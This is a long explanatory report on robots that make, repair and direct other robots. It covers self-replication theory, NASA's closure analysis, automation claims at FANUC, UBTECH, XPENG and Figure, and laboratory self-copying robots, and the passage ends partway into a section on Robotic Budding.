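# Robots that make, maintain and coordinate other robots: safety, oversight and economics

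## What it means for robots to make, repair and direct other robots

Robots have worked in factories since the early 1960s. Several companies now advertise plants in which robots help to build robots, and some forecasters expect the world's stock of robots to grow with less and less human labour. The idea goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that copies itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) presents a design, drawn up in the summer of 1980, for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. "Robots building robots" can mean a cart that carries motors across a factory floor or an industry that digs its own ore, and evidence about the first is of little help in judging the second.

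### Robots, embodied AI and remote control

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) bases its statistics on an international standard that defines a robot as "a programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". This means it has motors, a program and some ability to act without a person steering it. The familiar factory type is the industrial arm, which is jointed and has a fixed or moving base. ISO (2021), the body that publishes the standard, requires such an arm to be reprogrammable for different jobs and to move in at least three axes. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, usually two arms on legs or on a wheeled base. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) repeats the usual argument for this shape, which is that existing workplaces and tools already suit it.

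Embodied AI, or physical AI, is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as an arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that have learned their behaviour and run in a closed loop, in which they sense, decide, act and then sense the result. Many robots, such as an arm that replays the same welding path all day, fall outside this definition, so a factory can be highly automated with hardly any AI in it.

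Much of the recent interest in general-purpose robots comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. At each step, the network takes in the camera images, the instruction (such as "put the gearbox in the left tray") and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Researchers previously trained a separate controller for each robot, task and environment, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). The same survey reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a high score may not mean that a model is ready for a factory.

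Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance. It supplies much of the training data (about 10,000 hours for one model, π0), and it also lets a person handle what a robot can't do autonomously. ISO classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The distinction matters when measuring how much labour robots replace, because a person still does the work of a teleoperated robot from another location.

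In NASA's scheme, repair changes neither the number of machines nor their design mass, whereas replication adds a machine. Repair can still increase the number of working robots, because each one lasts longer. Direction is mostly done by software. A fleet-management program assigns tasks and routes to many robots at once, and it may run on a server that has no robot body.

### Four levels of involvement

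Robots can take part in making robots at four levels. A single screw in a robot's shoulder joint is enough to tell them apart.

1. **Robots move parts.** A wheeled cart brings a box of screws from the storeroom to a bench, where a person builds the robot.
2. **Robots assemble robots.** An arm drives the screws into the shoulder joint.
3. **Robots make the components.** A robot feeds steel rod into the lathe that cuts the screws, while others wind the motors and grind the gears.
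4. **Robots build and maintain the factories, mines and power supply.** They dig the iron ore, put up the building around the lathe and mend the power line that feeds it.

The phrase "robots building robots" is true at level 1 of any robot maker with automatic carts in its warehouse. If the carts broke down, people could push trolleys and production would continue much as before. At level 4, the phrase applies to nearly all of heavy industry, and the number of available workers would no longer limit output. The use of automatic carts, however widespread, is not evidence for this much larger claim.

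Factories need not reach the levels in order. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a computer-run line at the Ingersoll-Rand company that cut parts for hoists and winches with three operators and a supervisor per shift, where manual work would have taken about 30 operators. Making components with very few people is therefore decades old. They also report that the Japanese firm Fujitsu FANUC announced in 1980 a plant where robots would make robots "virtually without human intervention", with 100 supervisory staff. Even if the plant worked as planned, it saved labor only inside one building, and its steel, chips and electricity presumably still depended on many workers elsewhere.

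NASA's study group proposed a development programme whose steps roughly match levels 2 to 4. In Phase A a robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, copy its program to the duplicate and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to build another, which the group called the Fertility Test. In Phase B the robot would also make other useful products. In Phase C it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D only ores and soil. The group expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two phases, because the machines that make parts are also made of parts, and Phase D to be the hardest.

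### One robot, one factory, one industry

Three different things go by the name of self-reproduction, and a demonstration of one says little about the others.

Von Neumann imagined **a single robot that copies itself** and wanted to know what logical organisation it would need. In his informal version, the robot carries a memory tape and moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and either adds it to the copy or puts it back. The finished copy has a blank tape. The robot copies its own tape onto the blank one, then follows its last instruction, which is to switch the copy on.

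Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions for building the new body and once as data to copy onto the blank tape. This answers an old objection that a machine would need an endless series of descriptions to copy itself. The objection was that the machine needs a full description of itself, and since that description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann later worked out a mathematically rigorous version on an endless checkerboard, where each square can be in one of 29 states.

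Self-replication is therefore logically possible, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts. NASA's group used an example to show how much difficulty this assumption can hide. In it, a row of robots is finished except that each lacks a fuse. Once the first robot is working, it takes a fuse from a conveyor and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. The robot has literally reproduced, but nearly all the difficulty lay in making the row. The group suggested measuring such replication by the length of the shortest program that can do the copying in the given surroundings. That program would be short for the fuse robot. For a factory that starts from lunar soil, the group put the upper limit at roughly a trillion bits.

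A factory where robots make robots doesn't need any robot that can copy itself. One arm welds and another fits motors, but only the plant as a whole can make a robot. The plant doesn't copy itself either, so if it makes 10,000 robots this year, it will make 10,000 next year. For growth to compound, somebody has to use some of those robots to build more factories.

**A whole industry that reproduces itself** already exists, with people in it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point to the factories of the United States, which together can clearly produce more factories. Critics have objected that such an economy includes humans and depends on their reproduction. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. This is a reasonable definition, but it leaves aside the question that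 forecasts of robot growth are about, which is whether an economy could reproduce itself without people.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of what a production system needs that it can make for itself. NASA's group divided closure into matter (whether the system can shape all its materials), energy (whether it can generate its own power) and information (whether it can command all its processes). A factory controlled by remote operators could have full matter and energy closure but incomplete information closure. Vitamin parts are parts that a system must import because it cannot make them. The name comes from biology. People can reproduce, but they must get vitamin C from food because their bodies cannot make it.

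Filling one gap in closure tends to open others. A factory that lacks ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and then a way to make that machine's parts. NASA's group showed that whether this process ends depends on r, the average number of further new parts that each part on the list requires. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without end. If r is below 1, the list grows to 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), times its original length. At r = 0.5 it doubles, and at r = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. The group acknowledged that nobody in 1980 knew the smallest size at which a machine economy could supply itself.

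Its lunar factory design was an attempt to quantify the problem. A "seed" of 100 tons would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig soil, chemical plants would extract the elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts. The seed would produce 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. The group assumed both the mass and the time: 100 tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry, and one year was a trial value. It then estimated that this output would need 63 to 146 tons of equipment, and took this as tentative support for the design while calling the figures crude. Its growth table counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because the Sun is down for half of each lunar month.

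The closure figures need the same care. The study cites 90–96% closure, but that range comes from earlier work on space manufacturing plants that did not copy themselves. The group's own calculation concerns chemical elements. For each element it worked out how much soil the factory must process per kilogram of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the group set at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the lunar plains, so a machine that is one-tenth aluminium needs only about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so a machine with one gram of copper per kilogram needs about 75 kg of soil per kilogram. One batch of soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the total needed is the amount for whichever element requires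 the most soil.

The factory needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of output to reach 100% closure with a design pared down to 18 elements, and 2,984 kg with the 84 elements in the group's estimate based on American industry. In every case the group tried, 2 to 14 kg was enough to pass 90%. The last 10% took far more soil than the first 90%, and the group concluded that it might be cheaper to import the final 5–10%. Even with full closure in elements, the factory would still have to turn materials such as silicon into complex parts such as chips. The group named microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely vitamin parts, which would be imported rather than made on site.

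### A worked example: 95% closure

If a 100-ton factory reaches 95% closure by mass, each copy needs 5 tons from outside. That is a twentieth of the mass of shipping a whole factory, a saving that would be very valuable on the Moon. But the total imports grow with the number of copies. Going from one factory to two takes 5 tons, and going from 512 to 1,024 takes 2,560 tons. Unless outside supply grows as fast as the number of factories, it will limit how quickly they can multiply.

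The 5 tons must also contain the right mix of parts. If suppliers send enough chips for three copies of the factory, and the factory has enough steel for a thousand, it can build only three. To find the number of possible copies, divide the supply of each kind of part by the amount one copy needs and take the smallest result. Actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints, are also hard to do without. A humanoid missing one of its 28 actuators can lose much more than 4% of its ability to walk. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) applies this rule to space settlements and tracks each class of equipment separately, because structural material cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. In one of its calculations, a local plant making 100 tonnes a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but the plant still depends on imported inputs.

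A part's mass is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. Freitas and Merkle note that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, a ratio they put at around 35,000 to one. A system may be able to make nearly all of its own parts by mass, while the few percent it can't make include some of the hardest to manufacture.

On Earth, a robot maker can buy its chips, so it can grow even with low closure. Its growth is then limited by its suppliers' capacity and, as long as people staff those suppliers, by human labour. If the boundary is drawn around the whole world economy, there are no outside suppliers, and human work is the main thing that robots would have to replace.

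### What the evidence has to settle

Working factories and laboratory experiments provide direct evidence of how much robots now do in making other robots, and at which level. Assessing this requires looking at who makes the parts as well as who assembles them.

How fast could that share, and the number of robots, grow? *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably lead to explosive industrial expansion. No one can observe such an expansion yet, so the case rests on forecasts and growth models, and depends a good deal on their assumptions about closure.

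Whoever supplies vitamin parts, the parts robots cannot make themselves, can stop new robots from being built by withholding items such as chips, but this would not stop robots already at work. Freitas and Merkle count this dependence as a useful safety mechanism, and give the example of an engineered gut bacterium that dies within 72 hours outside the gut because it lacks a chemical it cannot make. NASA's group specified controls for its lunar factory that people outside could override at any time. On Earth, law is another means of correction, but Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) judge in *Embodied AI* that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from embodied AI.

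## Factories where robots already help make robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robot arms and machine tools, has used its own arms to make more arms for decades. It also makes many of the components. The humanoid robot factories that opened in 2025 and 2026 appear to automate less, though their owners have published less detail about them.

### FANUC's factories in Japan

FANUC's 1980 plan for a nearly unmanned robot plant has grown into a group of linked factories, which FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes. Robots feed the lathes that cut some motor parts, and they cast others and trim off the rough edges. They also assemble and test the amplifiers that supply current to the motors, starting from the circuit board. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection. The description of the robot factory doesn't say whether people or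 robots bolt the arms together, but IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot* reports more generally that thousands of robots help build FANUC's products.

The best-documented case of level 3, where robots make components, is a machining factory in Ibaraki Prefecture that opened in September 2018. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how a part moves through it. A robot picks a rough workpiece out of a jumbled bin with a magnet or a suction hand. Driverless carts link this stage to 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. After machining, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the burrs, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door. When a camera fails to find a workpiece, the system tries again instead of stopping. This matters because a cell that stops overnight may stand idle until somebody arrives.

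FANUC says its machining factories run unattended for "long hours, including nights and weekends", which would mean about 60 hours at a stretch. A figure of 30 days also circulates. The trade publication Industrial Automation India repeated it in January 2026, but added that people remain essential for maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC's more modest description is safer to rely on.

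Full automation took a long time even for a simple product. In 2000 FANUC opened a factory where robots cut, bend, weld and paint the metal cabinets that house its robot controllers. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* reports that small stoppages wasted time in the first building, so the company gave the second (2011) a new layout with buffers between machines, and added checks on bends and welds in the third (2016). Since 2022 FANUC has run a renewed version of the first building, where its stated goal is to work long hours "with minimal staff" rather than none.

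People keep other jobs as well. FANUC lists visual inspection and screw inspection as hard to automate, and workers share the assembly of spindles and heavy machine parts with collaborative robots (cobots), arms that can safely work next to a person. The Tsukuba plant controls its temperature partly to protect workers from heatstroke. FANUC's American subsidiary therefore overstated the case when it wrote in 2021 of "fully automated factories", though perhaps not by much for some buildings. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open-house tour of one of them, where a single worker with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment was such an unusual sight that the whole crowd turned to look.

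FANUC reaches level 4 to a small extent, because it builds some of the machines that make its robots. Workers and cobots assemble its Roboshot moulding machines, which then produce plastic parts for the company's motors and amplifiers. But its list of factories includes no plant for steel, chips, bearings or reducers (the precision gearboxes in robot joints that reduce motor speed to increase force), so these presumably come from suppliers.

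FANUC made about 8,000 robots a month in 2021 and had capacity for 11,000, according to IFR. Anderson counted more than 2,700 robots at work across 20 FANUC factories in 2014. Dividing a year's output by that number gives about 35 new robots per working robot. This estimate is very crude because the two counts are seven years apart and the same factories also make controllers and machine tools. But even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, robot labour inside the plant would not look like the main limit on output. With 27% of capacity unused, the limit was more likely orders or bought-in parts. Expansion still creates jobs, with 225 expected at a $90 million site that FANUC plans to complete in Michigan in late 2027, according to Drives & Controls' *Fanuc plans to invest $90m to expand US robot production* (2026).

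FANUC's competitors also use robots to make robots. In January 2023 the German robot maker KUKA and its partner Midea launched a 35-metre line in Foshan, China, on which arms drive screws into the chassis of other arms. A KUKA manager told Qiu (2023) that the line keeps running after the staff leave. ABB describes its $150 million robot plant in Shanghai as "fully automated", a claim that deserves the same caution as FANUC's. At a Yaskawa factory in Japan, in full operation since July 2026, arms that plan some of their own movements assemble more arms of the same kind. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that letting the arms retry a failed screw raised their success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%.

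### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot company, started production at a humanoid factory in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. The plant mainly makes Walker S and Cruzr robots. The fullest account is *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), a report for a Shenzhen news site with photographs from UBTECH.

Cruzr humanoids unstack and stack boxes, load parts and carry them around the plant, using 3D cameras to handle crooked boxes. This work is level 1. In final assembly, turntables rotate the half-built robot so that one station can reach every side. Cobots work there alongside driverless carts and power-assisted manipulators, which take the weight of heavy parts. People normally guide these manipulators, so workers evidently still do much of the assembly. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) likewise describes robots operating alongside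 staff.

The plant therefore partly reaches level 2, mostly through ordinary robot arms. In these accounts, the humanoids supply the parts, and cobots and people assemble them. UBTECH's slogan of robots making robots is accurate, but it does not mean that one humanoid builds another.

People are hard to remove from assembly because even a machine that rarely fails at a step can leave something for a person to fix on most robots. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, and the plant has a system that feeds each screw, sets the tightening force and records the result. UBTECH hasn't given a success rate for it. At Yaskawa's original 99%, a robot with 2,000 screws would have 20 failures on average. At 99.9% it would average two, and if failures are independent, only about one robot in seven would have none (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14).

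Finished robots then go through more than four hours of tests, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), which draws on a UBTECH statement. At the planned rate of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 would have to be undergoing tests at any time. An automated store holds 112 robots, less than 19 hours of output at that rate.

Siemens helped develop the software that schedules work at the Liuzhou plant and tracks each part. UBTECH's robots contain components from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Published descriptions of the plant cover the delivery of parts, assembly, testing and storage, but don't mention making motors, gears or chips, so the plant is not evidence of level 3.

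### XPENG's line and its 80% figure

XPENG, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its IRON humanoid on 8 September 2026. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that a robot completed automated final assembly at the launch and walked off the line. XPENG says more than 80% of the line's "core manufacturing processes" are automated. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) repeats the figure, but neither report breaks it down by step. Based on the company's claims, Level 2 is a fair rating. XPENG also says it developed all of its robot technology itself, but this doesn't mean it manufactures the motors and chips. It is unclear where the parts come from or what people do on the line.

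A percentage like this depends on what the company counts. Take an invented example in which assembling a humanoid by hand takes 100 steps. Eighty are simple and take one minute each, such as driving in a few screws. The other 20 are awkward and take ten minutes each, such as threading cables through a wrist. All together they take 280 minutes. A line that automates the 80 simple steps is 80% automated by number of steps, but people still do 200 minutes of work on each robot, so the labour saving is only 29%. (If the line automated the long steps instead, the saving would be larger than the percentage suggests.)

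The company can also choose which steps count as "core". It could leave out packing, rework, cleaning and repair, and the total excludes all work done before the parts arrive. If assembly accounts for a tenth of all the human work in a robot, including the work of making its motors, chips and steel, then the 29% saving in the example is only about 3% overall. We need to know the overall saving to judge whether robots could multiply without people, and we can infer very little about it from XPENG's 80% figure.

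XPENG plans to begin mass-producing robots by the end of 2026. The first will go to its own shops and industrial parks, where they will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items rather than make other robots.

### Agile Robots and Figure

Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research, makes its Agile ONE humanoid near Munich. In March 2026 it was still setting up production there (DirectIndustry, 2026). By September, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) described production lines on which robots assemble other robots, while people still do the trickiest parts, the hands and final assembly. This is level 2, and naming the steps people still do is more informative than giving a percentage. Agile Robots also relies on Chinese suppliers, though Koetsier doesn't list the parts they provide.

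The American company Figure has been the most open about what it buys. Figure's *BotQ*, published in March 2025, describes the plan for a factory of the same name. Figure assembles actuators, hands, batteries and complete robots itself, but buys many of the individual parts from outside vendors. The robot needs more than three dozen kinds of component, some of which require specialised processes such as motor winding or making flexible screens. Figure chose a few steps to automate first. A machine greases the gearboxes because it controls the amount better than a person with a grease gun, and a robot tests battery cells and loads them into the pack because it is much faster.

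Much of the time saved at BotQ came from redesigning Figure's humanoid rather than from using robots on the line. Figure changed parts it had machined from solid metal so that they could be formed with moulds and dies. Some parts that took more than a week to machine now take under 20 seconds. It also merged parts, which removes the work of joining them. These changes cut labour per robot but may not raise the automation percentage, because eliminated steps aren't counted.

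In its 2025 plan, Figure also promised that its humanoids would help build other humanoids "this year" by carrying goods between stations and assembling key components. In a 2026 update, Figure describes more than 150 networked workstations and hundreds of suppliers, and lists the finished robots' uses as research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. The list doesn't include work on BotQ's own line. Some humanoids may be working there anyway, but Figure would have had good reason to mention it after promising it so prominently. Until Figure reports otherwise, BotQ fits best at level 2, for a few steps that conventional automation performs.

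Koetsier at least described a plant from the floor. The accounts of Liuzhou, XPENG's line and BotQ all come from company statements, as do most of the details about FANUC. Such statements are decent evidence that a machine exists and can do a certain step, but they cannot show how often a person has to step in, how many hours the line runs in an ordinary week, or how many people work on it. Companies also choose what to announce, so a collection of announcements will make the industry look more automated than it is. The announcements from UBTECH, XPENG and Figure don't include the most useful number, which would be hours of human work per finished robot, with and without the automation, including work at suppliers.

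### Capacity, output and sales

UBTECH's two headline figures for the Liuzhou plant, one robot every ten minutes and a planned capacity of just over 10,000 robots a year, are consistent with roughly one shift a day. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours. One eight-hour shift on 250 days a year provides 2,000 hours, which leaves some time for stoppages. If the same line ran day and night all year, it would make about 52,600 robots. The planned capacity therefore doesn't depend on the plant running overnight without people.

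Ten minutes is also a design figure. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which Liuzhou could make in 19 or 20 shifts at its planned pace. Gasgoo gives this as an increase of 1,946.7% on a year earlier, which implies sales of about 45 in the first half of 2025. The company reported sales of 1,079 for the whole of 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), so about 1,034 of those came in the second half. If UBTECH counts full-size robots the same way in both reports, its sales fell by around 11% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, despite the year-on-year increase.

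Deliveries may simply bunch up at the end of the year, and all these sales came before the Liuzhou plant opened, so they don't show that it will stand idle. They do show that UBTECH's capacity has run ahead of its market. In November 2025 UBTECH planned a capacity of 5,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027, and the new plant meets the second target early. (The company sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, but most were smaller models than the ones Liuzhou mainly makes.)

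The first line at BotQ, Figure's plant, has a stated capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and Figure's 2026 update reports that the plant has reached one robot an hour. At that rate, the plant would make only 73% of the stated capacity even if it ran for all 8,760 hours in a year. The update also calls the rise from one robot a day to one an hour a 24-fold improvement, which is right only if the line runs 24 hours a day. On an eight-hour shift, the improvement would be eightfold. By the time of the update, Figure had delivered a little over 350 of the robots. More than 80% passed the final tests at the first attempt, and the rest needed further work.

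The fastest reported increase is at the Chinese company PrimeBOT, whose assembly capacity rose from 10 to 240 humanoids a day in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). The company also completed its 10,000th robot two weeks after its 5,000th, a rate of about 357 a day, which is well above the stated capacity. The two-week figure may be approximate, or the total may include robots from another line. A company can also expand quickly by adding benches and workers, so fast growth in output isn't evidence that robots are making robots.

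### How much work a humanoid does

In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, said that the company's Walker S2 humanoids were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, Irish Times, 2026). *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) names two of these tasks, stacking boxes and quality control. The estimate is unusually credible for a company figure because Tam had an obvious interest in giving a higher one. It does not cover harder work such as wiring a robot's wrist.

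Tam also said that manufacturers order the robots anyway because they fear that a competitor such as Tesla, which is developing its own humanoid, will gain a lead. Orders are therefore weak evidence that the robots already pay for themselves. MERICS says UBTECH's partnerships with large companies have so far been pilots and concept tests.

A slow robot can make up some of the difference by working longer. At 30 to 50% of a person's pace, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in 6 to 10 hours, or about one shift. This assumes that nobody has to supervise it or help it when it gets stuck, and that work could easily cancel the gain.

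UBTECH aims for its robots to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. Its September 2026 announcements about Liuzhou gave no new measurement for either the Walker S2 or the Cruzr robots that work in the plant.

Figure's earlier model, Figure 02, placed sheet-metal parts for welding in a ten-month trial at a BMW car factory in Spartanburg, in the United States. Rova's *Humanoid robots clock on at BMW's European factory* reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours, or about one every 50 seconds. It worked ten-hour shifts, so 1,250 hours amounts to 125 full shifts, a little under 60% of the weekdays in the period. The trial shows that a humanoid can keep up a simple, repetitive job in a real factory for months. But there is no comparable rate for a person doing the same job, and feeding parts to a welding station is again level 1 work.

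### Robots that look after robots

Robots still do little maintenance in working plants. The clearest example is battery swapping. The Walker S2 can change its own battery at a swap station, and UBTECH's brochure describes it choosing between a swap and a recharge based on how urgent its tasks are. Swapping lets the robot work almost continuously, as MERICS notes, but does not repair worn joints.

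FANUC has automated one maintenance job in its cabinet factory, where devices clean the dies, the shaped tools that form the metal. It has also reduced the need for repairs by replacing cables with wireless connections, and it monitors its machining factories for changes in accuracy that could lead to defects. Finding a fault is easier to automate than fixing it. Figure's software can trace many failures to their cause within minutes, and it lets a robot continue at reduced performance or recover safely from a minor fault. For repairs, Figure is building up a field-service operation with its own tools, upgrade programmes and recall campaigns. None of these companies reports a robot replacing a worn gearbox or motor in another robot as part of normal production.

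This gap could become more important as fleets grow. Assembly work depends on how many robots a company makes in a year, while maintenance work depends on how many are in use. If each robot needed one hour of a technician's time per week, a fleet of 10,000 would need 250 full-time technicians and a fleet of a million would need 25,000, even if the factory that made them had no workers.

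## Laboratory robots that copy or repair themselves

Since the early 2000s, researchers have built robots that assemble working copies of themselves, and some newer machines can also replace one of their own parts. These robots have an easier task than a factory does because people give them a few finished modules, with the motors and electronics already inside, and the robots only have to join them.

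### Copies from a few finished modules

Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian built one of the first robots that could copy itself at Johns Hopkins University in 2002–03. Freitas and Merkle reproduce its full procedure. The robot has four parts: a controller, two treads and a gripper with sensors. The experimenters first put a new controller at an assembly spot and the other three parts at known places on a 2-by-3-metre surface marked with lines. The robot follows a line to a part, grips it, carries it to the spot and pushes it into place, where magnets and shaped blocks correct small errors. After three trips the copy is complete. It switches itself on 20 seconds later, drives to the starting point and begins to build another copy.

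Each copy took 135 seconds. Suthakorn ran more than 20 trials and reported slight grasping errors in a few, which he attributed to badly placed parts. All the copies could repeat the process, so the robot passed the Fertility Test that NASA's group had proposed in 1980. The copying time is a poor guide to how fast such robots could multiply. At 135 seconds per doubling, one robot would become 67 million in less than an hour, but only if people had already made and laid out all the parts.

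The best-known experiment followed in the engineer Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University, where Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams developed a robot made of identical cubes (*Self-reproducing machines*, 2005). Each cube is about 10 cm across, weighs 625 grams and contains the complete copying program. Its two halves swivel against each other, and electromagnets on its faces grip or release other cubes.

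Cornell's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a tower of four cubes copies itself. It bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then picks up more cubes from "feeding stations" and adds them to the first. A tower cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy bends to help. Copying took about two and a half minutes, according to a figure caption from the paper, quoted by the blogger pmokeefe in *Robotics* (2005). People only refilled the two stations, but the robot drew its power from the table and could do nothing useful besides copying itself. The release gives no success rate. Lipson told a radio reporter that the robots needed cubes "in a very particular place and particular time" (KMUW, *Birds Do It, Bees Do It, Now Robots Do Too*, 2005).

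The Cornell team treated self-copying as a matter of degree. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007) reports that the team's measure gives a lower value to a robot that is very simple, makes imperfect copies or needs special surroundings. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had made a similar point in 1967. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, explains his idea of the *Rahmen* (frame), which is everything a system's surroundings must supply, from energy to prefabricated parts. A machine that needs a more elaborate frame is less independent. For the 2003 robot, the frame includes the lines on the floor.

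Some researchers have tried to make copying work in less orderly surroundings. Engineers at MIT worked on copying from components that arrive at random (*Machines making other machines*, 2005). Kaloutsakis and Chirikjian developed a robot that itself moves at random (*A stochastic self-replicating robot capable of hierarchical assembly*, 2011).

Chirikjian's laboratory also tried simpler parts. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembles six subsystems into an exact working replica in partly structured surroundings. Lee and Chirikjian counted the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems, and proposed a measure of replication that accounts for how complexity is distributed among the parts. This measure would presumably score NASA's fuse robots low. In *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer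 Control*, Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007) eliminated the computer, which would likely have been a vitamin part.

### Robot metabolism

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group has run the most extensive recent experiments. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the term "robot metabolism" for robots growing or mending themselves by taking in parts. To qualify, a robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

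The robots are built from a single type of module, the Truss Link, a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 cm. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so two links can snap together from a wide range of angles. To detach, a link contracts fully and pulls the magnet back inside its shell. Each link has its own motors, batteries and Wi-Fi controller. In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard controlled the links, either directly or by starting a scripted movement. The experiments therefore tested what the robots' bodies could do, but not whether software could direct them.

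In the main experiment, seven loose links became one robot on a carpeted course 3.9 metres long. Three links formed a star and three formed a triangle. The two shapes then joined to make a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster on a 10-degree downward slope. Larger robots weren't always faster. The triangle crawled at about a quarter of the speed of a single link, although unlike a single link it could steer.

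Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. Over 37 attempts, the team adjusted the course while the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the operator first succeeded on the sixth attempt. The team also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, with random commands, to find out how often the shapes would form by chance. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of runs, from starting positions chosen to match the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have formed with more runs, and that links could therefore "grow" even if they acted at random. They may be right, but a practised operator's success is weak evidence for this. Zero successes in 2,000 runs suggests a chance of less than about 0.15% per run.

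Another experiment came closer to copying. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, lowered the stick through a slot and lifted a connected star and triangle until they could close into a new tetrahedron. The published example took about ten minutes. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and the final version worked three times out of ten. A six-link tetrahedron weighs about 16.5 newtons, while a magnetic joint can hold only 13.7, so the helper had to brace its stick against the edge of the slot. The new robot had six links to its helper's seven, so it would need to find one more link before it could help in the same way. The paper doesn't report a second generation.

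The team tested two kinds of repair:

- **Rejoining.** Robots crawled off a 30 cm ledge, and when the fall broke their magnetic joints, the operator tried to put them back together. All three shapes recovered at least once, but several attempts failed, some because links rolled out of reach. The links themselves stayed intact.
- **Replacing a part.** A tetrahedron exchanged a "dead" walking stick for a spare. It latched onto the spare, the old link let go and rolled away down the slope, and the robot was walking again after a little over six minutes.

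The second test did replace a part, but the "dead" link released itself by contracting its own motors. Links are designed to do this when their batteries run low, before they lose all power. A link with a jammed motor probably couldn't release itself, and a practical repair system would have to handle such faults.

Wyder and colleagues expect robots to become too numerous and complex for human engineers to maintain, and call the applications of their work "distant but inevitable". Their experiments are better evidence that the applications are distant than that they are inevitable. Each link costs more than $200 in materials, and connectors and motor shafts sometimes came loose after repeated use, which the robots could not fix.

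### Robotic Budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported robots that produce complete copies. The robots in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are built from modules, each made of two hinged triangular frames with motors, a battery, a controller and magnets inside. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal.

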